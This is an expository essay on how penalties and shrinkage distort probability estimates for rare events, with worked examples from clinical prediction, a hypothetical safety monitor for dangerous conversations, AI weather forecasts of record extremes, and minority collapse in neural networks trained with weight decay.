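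Firth's penalty also gives very different answers from ridge in the million conversations. For the strong sign with 2 dangerous conversations out of 4, which ridge reduced to 0.03%, it gives 2.5 out of 5, so the estimate stays at 50%. For a sign that appears in four conversations, none of them dangerous, it gives 0.5 out of 5, or 10%, which is a thousand times the base rate. If the monitor had a thousand such signs, each in a separate set of four conversations, it would predict 400 dangerous conversations among 4,000 harmless ones, and the reviewers would be swamped.

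### Putting the average right again

Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections, and both make the average prediction equal the observed share of events.

FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction) starts with an ordinary Firth fit. It keeps the feature coefficients but replaces the intercept with one chosen by maximum likelihood. This multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same number.

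FLAC, Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate, instead adjusts for the imaginary cases. The analyst adds the fractional imaginary cases implied by Firth's penalty to the real ones, marks the imaginary ones with a yes/no feature, and fits the combined dataset by maximum likelihood. Half of the imaginary cases are events, and the marker's coefficient accounts for this, so their high event rate no longer raises the predictions for real people. The imaginary cases still pull the risk factor's coefficient toward zero, because the risk factor makes no difference to the outcome among them.

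| Method | Without the risk factor | With the risk factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.71% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.38% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.71% |

For the five people with the risk factor, Firth and FLIC raise the estimate above the observed 20% and FLAC lowers it, although all three methods start from the same penalty. Five people are too few to show which estimate is best, but in simulations with event rates from 1% to 10%, Puhr and colleagues found that both corrections also improved the predictions for individuals. Compared with Firth's penalty alone, FLIC reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) by up to 16% and FLAC by up to 23%.

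A correct average doesn't guarantee sensible estimates for each group, though. The monitor with a thousand harmless signs predicts about 500 dangerous conversations in total. To bring that down to 100, FLIC has to divide all the odds by more than five. The estimate for each harmless sign drops from 10% to about 2%, which is still far too high. The estimate for the strong sign, which was fine at 50%, drops to 16%.

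King and Zeng prefer a method whose probability estimates are biased on average. It first corrects the coefficients, much as Firth's does, and then adds a further correction to each small probability to allow for uncertainty about the coefficients. They reason that this uncertainty should make the probabilities less extreme, which for a rare event means higher. They point out that subtracting the further correction would make the probabilities approximately unbiased, but they add it because that gave smaller errors overall in their simulations.

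Puhr and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They show that King and Zeng's method overstates the average predicted probability by exactly twice as much as Firth's penalty does. In their simulations, King and Zeng's method overstated the average by up to 38.8%, and it had the largest errors in individual predictions in almost all settings. In the records of 440 heart surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications, Firth's penalty overstated the complication rate by 15% and King and Zeng's method overstated it by 30%.

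The number of features may explain much of this disagreement, because King and Zeng's method adds more events to the predicted total when the model has more coefficients. Their main simulation had one feature and about 28 events, so the method adds only about two events, which is harmless. Puhr and colleagues used ten features, so it adds about eleven, which can be a serious error because the true total was sometimes only 25.

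### Penalised intercepts and add-one smoothing

An analyst can also accidentally raise the average by using software that penalises the intercept, such as the scikit-learn solver mentioned earlier. With a ridge penalty and only an intercept in the model, the predicted number of events exceeds the observed number by λ times the size of the intercept. The intercept for a rare event is a large negative number, around −9 or −11 here, so with λ = 1 the model predicts about ten too many dangerous conversations.

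In *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, Rahman and Sultana (2017) report that Greenland and Mansournia argued strongly against putting a prior on the intercept, to avoid this bias. A very weak prior adds little bias. The default recommended by Gelman and colleagues includes a Cauchy prior with a scale of 10 on the intercept, and in simulations by Puhr and colleagues this default moved the average prediction by less than 0.3% of its value.

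Add-one smoothing is designed to raise estimates for rare events. It adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the data, so k events in n cases give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). In the simplest model, King and Zeng's preferred method gives almost the same estimate, because each of its two steps adds about half an event.

Here are the predicted numbers of dangerous conversations in a million from three models that have only an intercept:

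| Observed | Firth | Add-one | Ridge with a penalised intercept, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.5 | 101 | 109 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 |

The bottom row shows the main attraction of these methods, which is that all three penalties give a positive probability to a danger that has never occurred. Maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which would be reckless to believe after a million conversations, let alone a hundred. But the highest of the three penalised estimates is more than twenty times the lowest on the same data, because when there are no events, the estimate depends mostly on how many imaginary ones the method adds.

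With many categories, add-one smoothing pulls each category's estimate toward an equal share. Say a monitor has sorted 10,000 conversations into 1,000 possible topics. Smoothing adds one conversation to every topic, which brings the total to 11,000. A topic that accounted for half of the conversations falls from 50% to 45.5%, and a topic that has never come up rises from zero to 0.009%. A topic with ten conversations stays at 0.1%, because that is already an equal share. Estimates rise for all rarer topics and fall for all more common ones. This is ordinary shrinkage toward the typical, and it overrepresents rare topics. If the true share of an unseen topic is one in a million, the smoothed estimate is about ninety times too high.

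The same penalty can raise or lower estimates depending on how a model represents probability. *Covariate-Indexed Inclusion Probabilities on Unbalanced Panels* (Schneider, 2026) studies models that fit a flexible, non-negative curve, with a penalty that pulls the curve toward zero. In one version the curve is the probability itself, so the penalty makes the predictions add up to less than the observed number of events. In the other the curve is minus the logarithm of the probability, so pulling it toward zero pulls the probability toward one, and the predictions end up above the observed frequencies.

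If the curve is a constant, a penalty of strength λ acts like adding λ harmless cases in the first version and λ events in the second. With ten dangerous conversations in a million and λ = 1, the first version still predicts ten, and the second predicts eleven. Schneider recommends the second version for rare events. In a test on monthly failures of American stocks, which happen in 0.25% of cases, it predicted better than ordinary logistic regression.

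### What happens in a single dataset

Bias is an average over many possible datasets, but a hospital building a risk score has only one. Researchers in clinical prediction have simulated thousands of small datasets to see how a penalty affects the model in each. They mostly judge the result by the calibration slope, which they get by fitting a logistic regression to new cases with the model's log-odds as the only feature. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks vary too little, as in the glaucoma model, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

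Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, ran 60 scenarios with 1,000 datasets in each. The datasets ranged from 30 to 5,000 patients, the event rate was 10% or 50%, and they tested every model on a simulated population of a million. In one of the harder scenarios, each dataset had 150 patients, 15 events and five unrelated predictors:

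| Method | Median slope | Middle 90% of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.67 | 0.41 to 1.10 |
| Firth | 0.74 | 0.47 to 1.21 |
| Uniform shrinkage (bootstrap) | 0.89 | 0.53 to 1.83 |
| Lasso | 1.01 | 0.54 to 10 |
| Ridge | 1.11 | 0.60 to 4.79 |

(Uniform shrinkage multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, which the analyst estimates by refitting the model to resampled data. The 10 for the lasso is an arbitrary value that stands for models in which it deleted every predictor.)

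The median slope is almost perfect for the lasso and much better for ridge than for no penalty, but the ranges look far worse. Suppose a patient's true risk is 50%, and a model ranks patients correctly and gets the average risk of 10% right. The model would estimate this patient's risk at about 15% with a slope of 4.79, and at 96% with a slope of 0.41, which is at the bad end for maximum likelihood. An unpenalised model tends to exaggerate high risks. A penalised one usually exaggerates them less, but occasionally shrinks them almost to the average.

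More data reduces the problem. The middle 90% of ridge slopes ran from 0.78 to 1.56 with 50 events among 500 patients, and from 0.90 to 1.17 with 250 events among 2,500.

As in the last section's simulations, the penalties tended to be strong in datasets that needed little shrinkage. Van Calster and colleagues found that the shrinkage a method applied was usually negatively correlated with the shrinkage that would have given a slope of 1. The exception was Firth's penalty, which has nothing to tune, but it didn't shrink very much. The correlation is negative because a predictor that looks stronger in a sample than it really is also looks strong in the parts of the sample that cross-validation holds out. Cross-validation therefore chooses a light penalty when the model needs heavy shrinkage. When a predictor looks too weak, cross-validation chooses a heavy penalty that the model doesn't need.

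They give one real case, a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Its developers considered 52 coefficients with only 191 cancers among 754 patients, so they had reason to expect predicted risks that were too extreme. Without shrinkage, the calibration slope in 312 other patients was 1.09, which means the predictions were already slightly too moderate. A standard shrinkage formula would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and raised the slope to 1.22. The test group was small, so chance may account for some of this, but the developers could not have known beforehand that shrinkage would hurt in their dataset.

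Šinkovec and colleagues attributed much of the problem to tuning. They generated 500 datasets like the two in the last section, each with 100 people and an event rate of about 10%. Cross-validation chose the smallest available penalty in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. The median slope of the resulting models was only 0.07, but a quarter had slopes above 18.4, so they gave practically everyone the same risk. The middle half of the slopes ran from 0.60 to 1.60 with a penalty fixed in advance, and from 0.53 to 1.77 with FLIC.

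The smallest penalty also produces an underestimate. Each dataset had about twenty people without the feature, and their true risk was 4.5%. There is around a 40% chance that none of them had the event, which is close to how often cross-validation chose the smallest penalty. In such a dataset, a prediction of zero risk matches the outcome of every held-out person in that group. The model therefore ends up with a risk of practically zero for the group, and a stronger penalty would have raised that estimate.

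Across the 88 settings of the main simulations, some with as many as 1,000 people, tuned ridge had a median slope fairly close to 1, but the slopes varied a great deal, and some models were badly off even with 500 people. Fixed penalties gave much steadier slopes, but they left the predicted risks too extreme when the true effects were modest or the model included useless predictors. When there were useless predictors, cross-validation also generally gave smaller prediction errors. In a real dataset with 60 events among 275 patients, which met the recommended sample size, the choice mattered much less, and the slopes in 1,539 other patients were all between 0.87 and 1.16.

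Events were rarer in two of the other studies. In one, Rahman and Sultana simulated datasets of 120 people with an event rate of 5.5%, or about seven events each. The true coefficient of a yes/no predictor was 0.9. Ridge estimated it at 0.58 on average, 35% too low, whereas Firth's penalty gave 0.87 and maximum likelihood 0.80. The ridge estimates had a smaller mean squared error than the others, 0.36 compared with 0.66 for maximum likelihood, because they varied less. But the ridge software failed to reach a solution in 51% of the datasets, and the averages exclude those datasets.

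The lowest event rate Puhr and colleagues tested was 1%, with 3,000 people, about 30 events and ten predictors. When the predictors had modest effects, the average slope was 0.51 with maximum likelihood, 0.58 with FLAC and 1.35 with ridge. Ridge also had by far the most variable slopes. But its typical error in an individual's risk was 0.60 percentage points, against 0.84 for maximum likelihood, and it had the smallest error in 44 of their 45 settings. Most people have a low risk, and ridge does well on them. When they broke down errors by level of risk in a setting with a 2% event rate, ridge strongly overestimated the small risks and underestimated the large ones. So a method can be the most accurate on average and still be the wrong choice for finding the few people at high risk.

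In the most recent of these comparisons, *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise between fixed and tuned penalties. They attribute much of the overshrinking to the use of one penalty for every coefficient. They drew 400 samples of 100 people from a Dutch health study of 21,570 and predicted blood pressure, a measurement rather than a yes/no event. Ridge shrank the coefficient of body mass index too much because this strong predictor shared its penalty with weak ones. Giving a separate penalty to three predictors already known to matter reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 16%.

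For yes/no outcomes, they tried "local" shrinkage, in which each coefficient has its own penalty and a prior keeps those penalties from becoming extreme. They compared it with maximum likelihood, Firth's penalty and a ridge penalty fixed at λ = 2. With weak or moderate predictors, fixed ridge had calibration slopes about as good as Firth's. When they made the predictors three times stronger, fixed ridge shrank the coefficients too much. This is expected, since λ = 2 amounts to being 95% sure beforehand that a coefficient lies between −1.4 and 1.4, and the strongest one was now 2.4. Local shrinkage did better than Firth's penalty when the predictors were weak and roughly matched it otherwise.

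That is promising for rare dangers, where a strong warning sign needs to be penalised less than the useless signs around it. But van de Wiel and colleagues used only 50 training sets of 100 people for each strength of predictor, and half of the people had the event. A monitor trained on two dangerous examples has far less evidence that one of its coefficients should be penalised less than the rest.

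## If an estimate looks too low after the event, was it wrong?

After a disaster, people go back to the forecast and usually find that it seems too low. This is weak evidence against the forecaster, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts look too low to anyone who checks only the cases that ended badly.

Suppose a monitor's probabilities exactly match the shares in the original table for the million conversations. Of the 100 dangerous conversations, 20 got a probability of 50%, and the other 80 got 0.02% or less. Anyone who investigated one of those 80 afterwards would find that the monitor had rated it almost certainly harmless. The average over all 100 is 10%, yet nobody could do better with the two warning signs available. A monitor that gave every conversation a probability of 50% would have an average five times as high on the dangerous ones, but it would predict 500,000 dangerous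 conversations instead of 100.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a more everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only such days, the demand forecasts will look too low even if they are calibrated.

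Lerch and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a forecaster can predict a third of the variation in an outcome and the rest is noise. The perfect forecast uses all of the predictable part. A second forecast is always the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
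|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecast's overall, but it is the smallest of the three on the extreme outcomes. When noise is a small part of the variation, the perfect forecast wins on the extremes too. So the trap is worst for events that are hard to predict, which includes a good many disasters. (Tests that score a language model only on text that turned out to be rare can fall into it as well.)

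One way to avoid this problem is to sort the cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Another is to use a score that emphasises the extreme range but still counts every case, so that it penalises a forecast for putting probability on an extreme that did not occur. With these scores, the perfect forecast ranked first again in the simulation.

### Sorting by truth and sorting by estimate

A small example shows how the same estimates can be too low and exactly right. Let some quantity vary between cases with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let each measurement of it add an error that also has a variance of 1. Both follow normal distributions. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is then

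estimate = measurement × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = measurement / 2

*On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) gives the same formula for experiments that compare two versions of a product.

When the true value is 4, the measurements average 4, so the estimates average 2, half the true value. But every case with an estimate of 2 had a measurement of 4, and the true values of those cases average 2, so the estimate needs no correction.

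Both statements hold because true values of 4 are so rare. A measurement of 4 usually comes from a true value nearer 2 and a large error, and only about 1 in 430 such measurements comes from a true value above 4. Doubling the estimates would make them right on average for the first group but too high for the second. It would restore the raw measurements, which are right on average for any given true value but have twice the mean squared error of the original estimates.

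An estimate from imperfect data cannot be both unbiased (right on average for each true value) and calibrated (equal to the average true value among cases given that estimate). Consonni and Veronese state in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* that if the true values follow a proper distribution with a finite mean, an estimate with both properties must equal the truth. The proof is short when the variances are finite. Let e be the estimate and t the truth. If e is unbiased, the average of e × t equals the average of t². If e is calibrated, the average of e × t also equals the average of e². The average of (e − t)² is then zero, so e must equal t.

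A low estimate can still be wrong, because halving the measurement is right only if the prior is right. If the true values had a variance of 4, the correct multiplier would be 0.8, and the true values in cases estimated at 2 would average 3.2. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* calls the normal prior a strong assumption and suggests using past experiments to choose a better prior.

Ridge underestimated the largest true risks in the clinical simulations, but any calibrated method working from limited data would do so to some extent. Ridge's calibration slopes above 1 are better evidence that it flattened risks too much, because they measure how outcomes vary with estimated risk.

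### Forecasting the mean and forecasting the distribution

The estimate in the example is a mean, and a mean can stay moderate while the chance of an extreme rises a great deal:

| Measurement | Mean of the true value | Probability that the true value exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 3 | 8% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |

With a measurement of 6, the mean is still below 4, but the probability that the true value exceeds 4 is about 2,500 times the base rate. Counting how often the means exceed a high threshold will also underestimate how often the true values do. True values exceed 2 in 2.3% of cases, but the means do so in only 0.23%.

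Training with squared error produces a mean, because the mean is the single number with the smallest expected squared error. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, the best forecast by that standard is 35°C, a temperature that won't occur. A forecast of the whole distribution can include the 50% chance of 40°C.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas conventional models solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Record-breaking weather is a hard test for the AI models because, by definition, it is more extreme than any local example in the data used to define the record.

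Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They looked for values in 2020 that broke each place's monthly records from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, counting every grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES overall at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). But HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times.

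The AI models also forecast too few records, and their underestimates grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

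However, a growing shortfall is not good evidence of a cap. In the normal example, the perfect estimate falls short by 1 when the true value is 2, by 2 when it is 4 and by 3 when it is 6. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, given the same information, an ideal forecast of the mean underestimates outcomes selected for being extreme, and that a stricter selection never makes the shortfall smaller.

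Zhang and colleagues took some precautions against the forecaster's dilemma. They compared the operational version of GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one followed, and HRES still did better. The gap between HRES and the AI models was also widest at short lead times, when weather is most predictable and the dilemma should matter least, so something else must have contributed to the gap.

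*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes HRES's advantage over the three AI models on records to the kinds of forecast being compared. Squared-error training makes the AI models estimate a mean, while HRES is a single simulation of one possible future. This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES came closer on the records that happened. A simulation drawn at random from the correct distribution would, on average, fall short of those records by as much as the mean does, because its random departure from the mean is unrelated to the weather that followed. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time.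 Either HRES used better information than the ensemble, or it was systematically warmer in those cases, or the data used as the truth favoured it.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared these models on equal terms by converting each model's single-number forecasts into probability distributions. Their method assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a higher distribution. They then scored the part of each distribution beyond an extreme threshold, over all cases. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking thresholds. So the AI forecasts were muted, but they still contained the information needed to recognise an extreme. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so a forecaster might not get the full benefit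 on future weather.

### Models that forecast the whole distribution

Zhang and colleagues did not test probabilistic AI models, but they expected such models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events. Physics World reports that the team is now testing some. Two other groups published tests of probabilistic AI models in October 2026, and both found that the AI models generally did better than the physics-based ensemble on temperature records.

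An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and the share of them that breaks the record is used as the probability of a new record. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't, so lower scores are better.

Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours. They compared them with the European Centre's ensemble, both in its raw form and with a statistical correction of the kind that weather services apply. The Brier scores and ratios here are for 72-hour forecasts, and the last column covers all lead times:

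| System | Improvement in Brier score for records | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | (baseline) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Only the raw physics-based ensemble underrepresented records here, with 48% more occurring than its probabilities implied. In the last column, the corrected version looks as good as the AI models, but only because it forecasts too many records, which is a mild case of the extremist's strategy. Its Brier score is worse than theirs.

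Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) on heat, cold and wind in 2022, at lead times of 2 to 10 days. All four had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records at every lead time. For wind records, three were better and the small GenCast was worse, by 22% at two days. On a second score, which also measures how well a forecast predicts the size of a record, the AI systems' advantage for heat was 18% to 34% at two days and 2% to 10% at ten days.

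For heat at least two local standard deviations above the old record, the AI systems' advantage on this second score grew to between 55% and 62% in two-day forecasts. This seems to be evidence against a cap, though it rests on only 28 observed cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Much of the advantage arose because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often.

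WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen scored better than the physics-based ensemble but still gave this extreme heat about a third too little probability in total. Even at the level of the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on the second score for heat came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but anyone worried about missed dangers should look separately at the cases in which a record did fall. The results for extreme cold are more reassuring. When cold went at least two standard deviations past the record, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

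### Which observations count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers check forecasts against reconstructions. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather made with one fixed, older version of the European Centre's model. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, which has finer detail and comes from a newer model. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

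The choice can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single-number forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. These are the typical errors (root mean squared, in °C) of two-day forecasts, for heat records identified in ERA5:

| Model | Checked against ERA5 | Checked against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
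| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Zhang and colleagues mostly checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, which is standard practice. Here that would mean comparing GraphCast's 1.42 with HRES's 0.87. In a separate comparison, they checked both HRES and operational AI models against HRES-fc0, and HRES did better. But the table suggests that HRES might have done worse if they had checked everything against ERA5. Zhang and colleagues' result for wind depends less on the choice of dataset, since HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

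The probabilistic results also depend on the reference. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 for their main results. When they switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 at 72 hours, though not at 84. They then compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. That favours the AI models, at least for heat in 2022. Even so, about half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

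### From weather to other rare events

The weather studies undermine the common inference that a model that underestimated the worst cases must be unable to represent them. They are weaker evidence about dangers of a completely new kind, because a record for one place may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere. A test year also contains thousands of local records to check against, whereas a monitor for catastrophes might have two examples.

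They also don't test the effect of a penalty. Training on squared error teaches a model to predict the mean, so its forecast is moderate when the mean is. More data won't change that, but forecasting the whole distribution will. A penalty's effect usually fades with more examples, but it can distort a probability as easily as a mean.

For a yes/no event coded as 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of the event, so it determines the whole distribution. If a monitor gives a conversation a 0.03% chance of being dangerous, there is no wider distribution that gives danger a higher probability. One dangerous conversation with that estimate proves little, since about 3 in 10,000 should be dangerous. But if half of many conversations with that estimate turn out to be dangerous, the estimate was wrong.

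## Do neural networks trained with weight decay lose rare classes?

A neural network learns its own features, so a strong enough penalty on its weights stops it from learning any feature for a rare danger, which is worse than shrinking a coefficient. With ordinary weight decay, though, image classifiers usually fit their rare training examples but fail on new ones, and it isn't clear that weaker decay would help.

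### A network reduced to its last layer

An image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer holds a weight vector for each class and combines it with the features to get a score for that class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer is simple, but the earlier layers are too complicated for anyone to work out exactly how training will change them.

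*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified model that leaves out the earlier layers. The model treats the features of every training image as free variables, as though the earlier layers could produce any features. It limits only the average size of the features and of the last layer's weights, which stands in for weight decay.

If every class has the same number of images, the best solution gives all the images in a class the same features and spreads the classes as far apart as possible. With ten classes, any two classes' weight vectors are about 96° apart. As the ratio of images in common classes to images in rare ones rises, the rare classes' weight vectors move closer together, and above a certain ratio they are identical. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability for any image. Fang and colleagues named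 this minority collapse.

The model predicted the collapse before anyone had observed it. Fang and colleagues then trained two kinds of network, VGG and ResNet, on two collections of small images with ten classes each, and found the collapse there too, but only when the classes were extremely imbalanced. With a weight decay of 0.0005, a ResNet18 with seven common classes and three rare ones collapsed at a ratio of 5,000 to 1 on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), which leaves one image in each rare class, and at 3,000 to 1 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which leaves two. With weight decay ten times stronger, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 was enough, according to *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of the same phenomenon.

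A collapse barely affects average training accuracy. If five classes are a thousand times more common than the other five, getting every rare image wrong lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Where the threshold comes from

Fang and colleagues proved that the rare classes merge as the ratio goes to infinity, and they found the finite threshold only numerically. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived it exactly for a close relative of the model. They put one squared penalty on the last layer's weights, with strength λ_W, and another on the features, with strength λ_H. The combined strength is λ_Z = √(λ_W·λ_H). If each rare class has n_B images and the whole training set has N, the rare classes become indistinguishable once

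λ_Z > √n_B / N

A short calculation gives the same answer. If a network gives all its rare classes the same score, then to separate them, training has to add a small vector of length w to each rare class's weights and one of length h to the features of its images, in directions that cancel out across the rare classes. This raises the score of the correct class by wh for each of its n_B images. The loss is an average over N images, so it falls by about n_B·wh/N. The penalties rise by λ_W·w²/2 + n_B·λ_H·h²/2, and the smallest such increase for a given product wh is λ_Z·√n_B·wh. Separating the classes therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalties only if n_B/N is greater than λ_Z·√n_B, which is the condition λ_Z < √n_B/N.

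The gain from a separation and the penalty on it are both proportional to wh, so if a small separation isn't worthwhile, no separation is. Squared penalties on two factors amount to an absolute-value penalty on their product, so the network behaves like the lasso even though each factor's penalty is squared, as in ridge regression. It can therefore remove a distinction that ridge regression would only shrink.

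Hong and Ling tested this on CIFAR-10, with 500 images in each of five classes and 100 in each of the other five. With 3,000 images in total, the predicted threshold is √100/3,000, or about 0.0033. They trained a ResNet18 at a range of penalty strengths, and the rare classes merged at 0.0033. With three common classes and seven rare ones, the predicted threshold was 0.0045, and the rare classes merged there too.

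In a second test, they fixed λ_Z at 0.005, kept 100 images in each of five rare classes, and added images to the five common ones. The rare classes stayed distinct until each common class had about 300 images. The added images reduced the rare classes' weight in the average loss, while the penalty stayed the same.

However, Hong and Ling switched off ordinary weight decay and penalised the features and last-layer weights directly, to match the penalty in the formula. Ordinary weight decay affects the features only indirectly, through the weights of earlier layers, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues say it is unclear how to translate it into a value of λ, or whether that is possible. The threshold of 0.0033 is also about a hundred times the λ_Z that Hong and Ling used in their other experiments. So the formula explains why a collapse occurs and what makes it more likely, but nobody can use it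 to predict which classes will survive a weight decay of 0.0005.

### What the network can still detect

A collapse doesn't necessarily hide a danger. In Hong and Ling's model, just above the threshold, an image from a rare class still lowers the scores of all the common classes and raises those of all the rare classes equally. One can tell from the scores that the image belongs to a rare class, but not which one. This may be good enough for a safety monitor, since a reviewer who receives the alarm can identify the class.

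Under a stronger penalty, the network has no feature for the rare classes. Their scores no longer depend on the image, and every image from a rare class gets the same default set of scores. A rare image still differs from a common one because it doesn't raise any common class's score, but a monitor could hardly rely on that, since an unfamiliar but harmless input might do the same. Hong and Ling's ResNet18 only partly reached this state. At λ_Z = 0.0063, images from the rare classes moved the scores by only about 10⁻⁷, but images from the common classes still moved the rare classes' scores by about 10⁻³. By λ_Z = 0.0069, slightly below the predicted 0.0075, all ten classes had merged.

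The intermediate stage may not always exist. Most networks pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model whose features can't be negative and whose last layer has no intercept. In this model, each class has its own threshold for the penalty, which would be 0.0032 for the classes with 100 images. Above that threshold, the features of the class become zero, and the network gives its images a 10% probability of belonging to each of the ten classes. Hong and Ling observed the intermediate stage in a ResNet18, whose features normally pass through a ReLU, so its absence from this model may depend on leaving out the intercept.

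The same kind of calculation works for the million conversations. Suppose a monitor has six outputs, one for harmless conversations and five for different kinds of danger, with 20 training examples of each kind. With an unpenalised intercept, the model gives two thresholds:

| Combined penalty λ_Z | What the monitor can detect |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0000045 | Whether a conversation is dangerous, and which kind of danger it is |
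| 0.0000045 to 0.000011 | Whether it is dangerous, but not which kind |
| Above 0.000011 | Nothing: every conversation gets the base rates |

In the middle row, the network has pooled the examples of the five kinds of danger, much as the examples of words with similar meanings were pooled in the hotel reviews. A monitor with only two outputs, "dangerous" and "harmless", can't suffer minority collapse, because it has only one rare class. It can still end up in the bottom row, which happens here once λ_Z exceeds about 0.000014.

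### Weaker penalties and larger datasets

Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the simplified model has no collapse at any finite ratio, and they show that a small enough penalty doesn't cause one either. In the best unpenalised solution, the network fits every training image, rare or common, by the same margin. The weight vectors of the rare classes still move closer together as the imbalance grows, but slowly. With ten classes, half of them rare, their formula gives an angle between two rare classes' weight vectors of 88° at a ratio of 10, 70° at 100 and 48° at 1,000.

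These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. In the accompanying experiments, real networks matched the theory less closely as the class imbalance increased.

Collecting more data does not reliably protect rare classes. Hong and Ling prove that if the ratio between common and rare classes stays the same while the dataset grows, the effect of the imbalance fades and the classes end up equally spaced. The convergence is slow, with a remaining discrepancy of the order of 1/log N. The result also assumes that N·λ_Z stays constant, so λ_Z has to fall as the dataset grows. If λ_Z stays fixed, more data makes a collapse more likely. With ten times as many images in every class, the threshold in the CIFAR-10 example drops from 0.0033 to 0.0011, so a penalty of 0.002, which was below the old threshold, now merges the rare classes.

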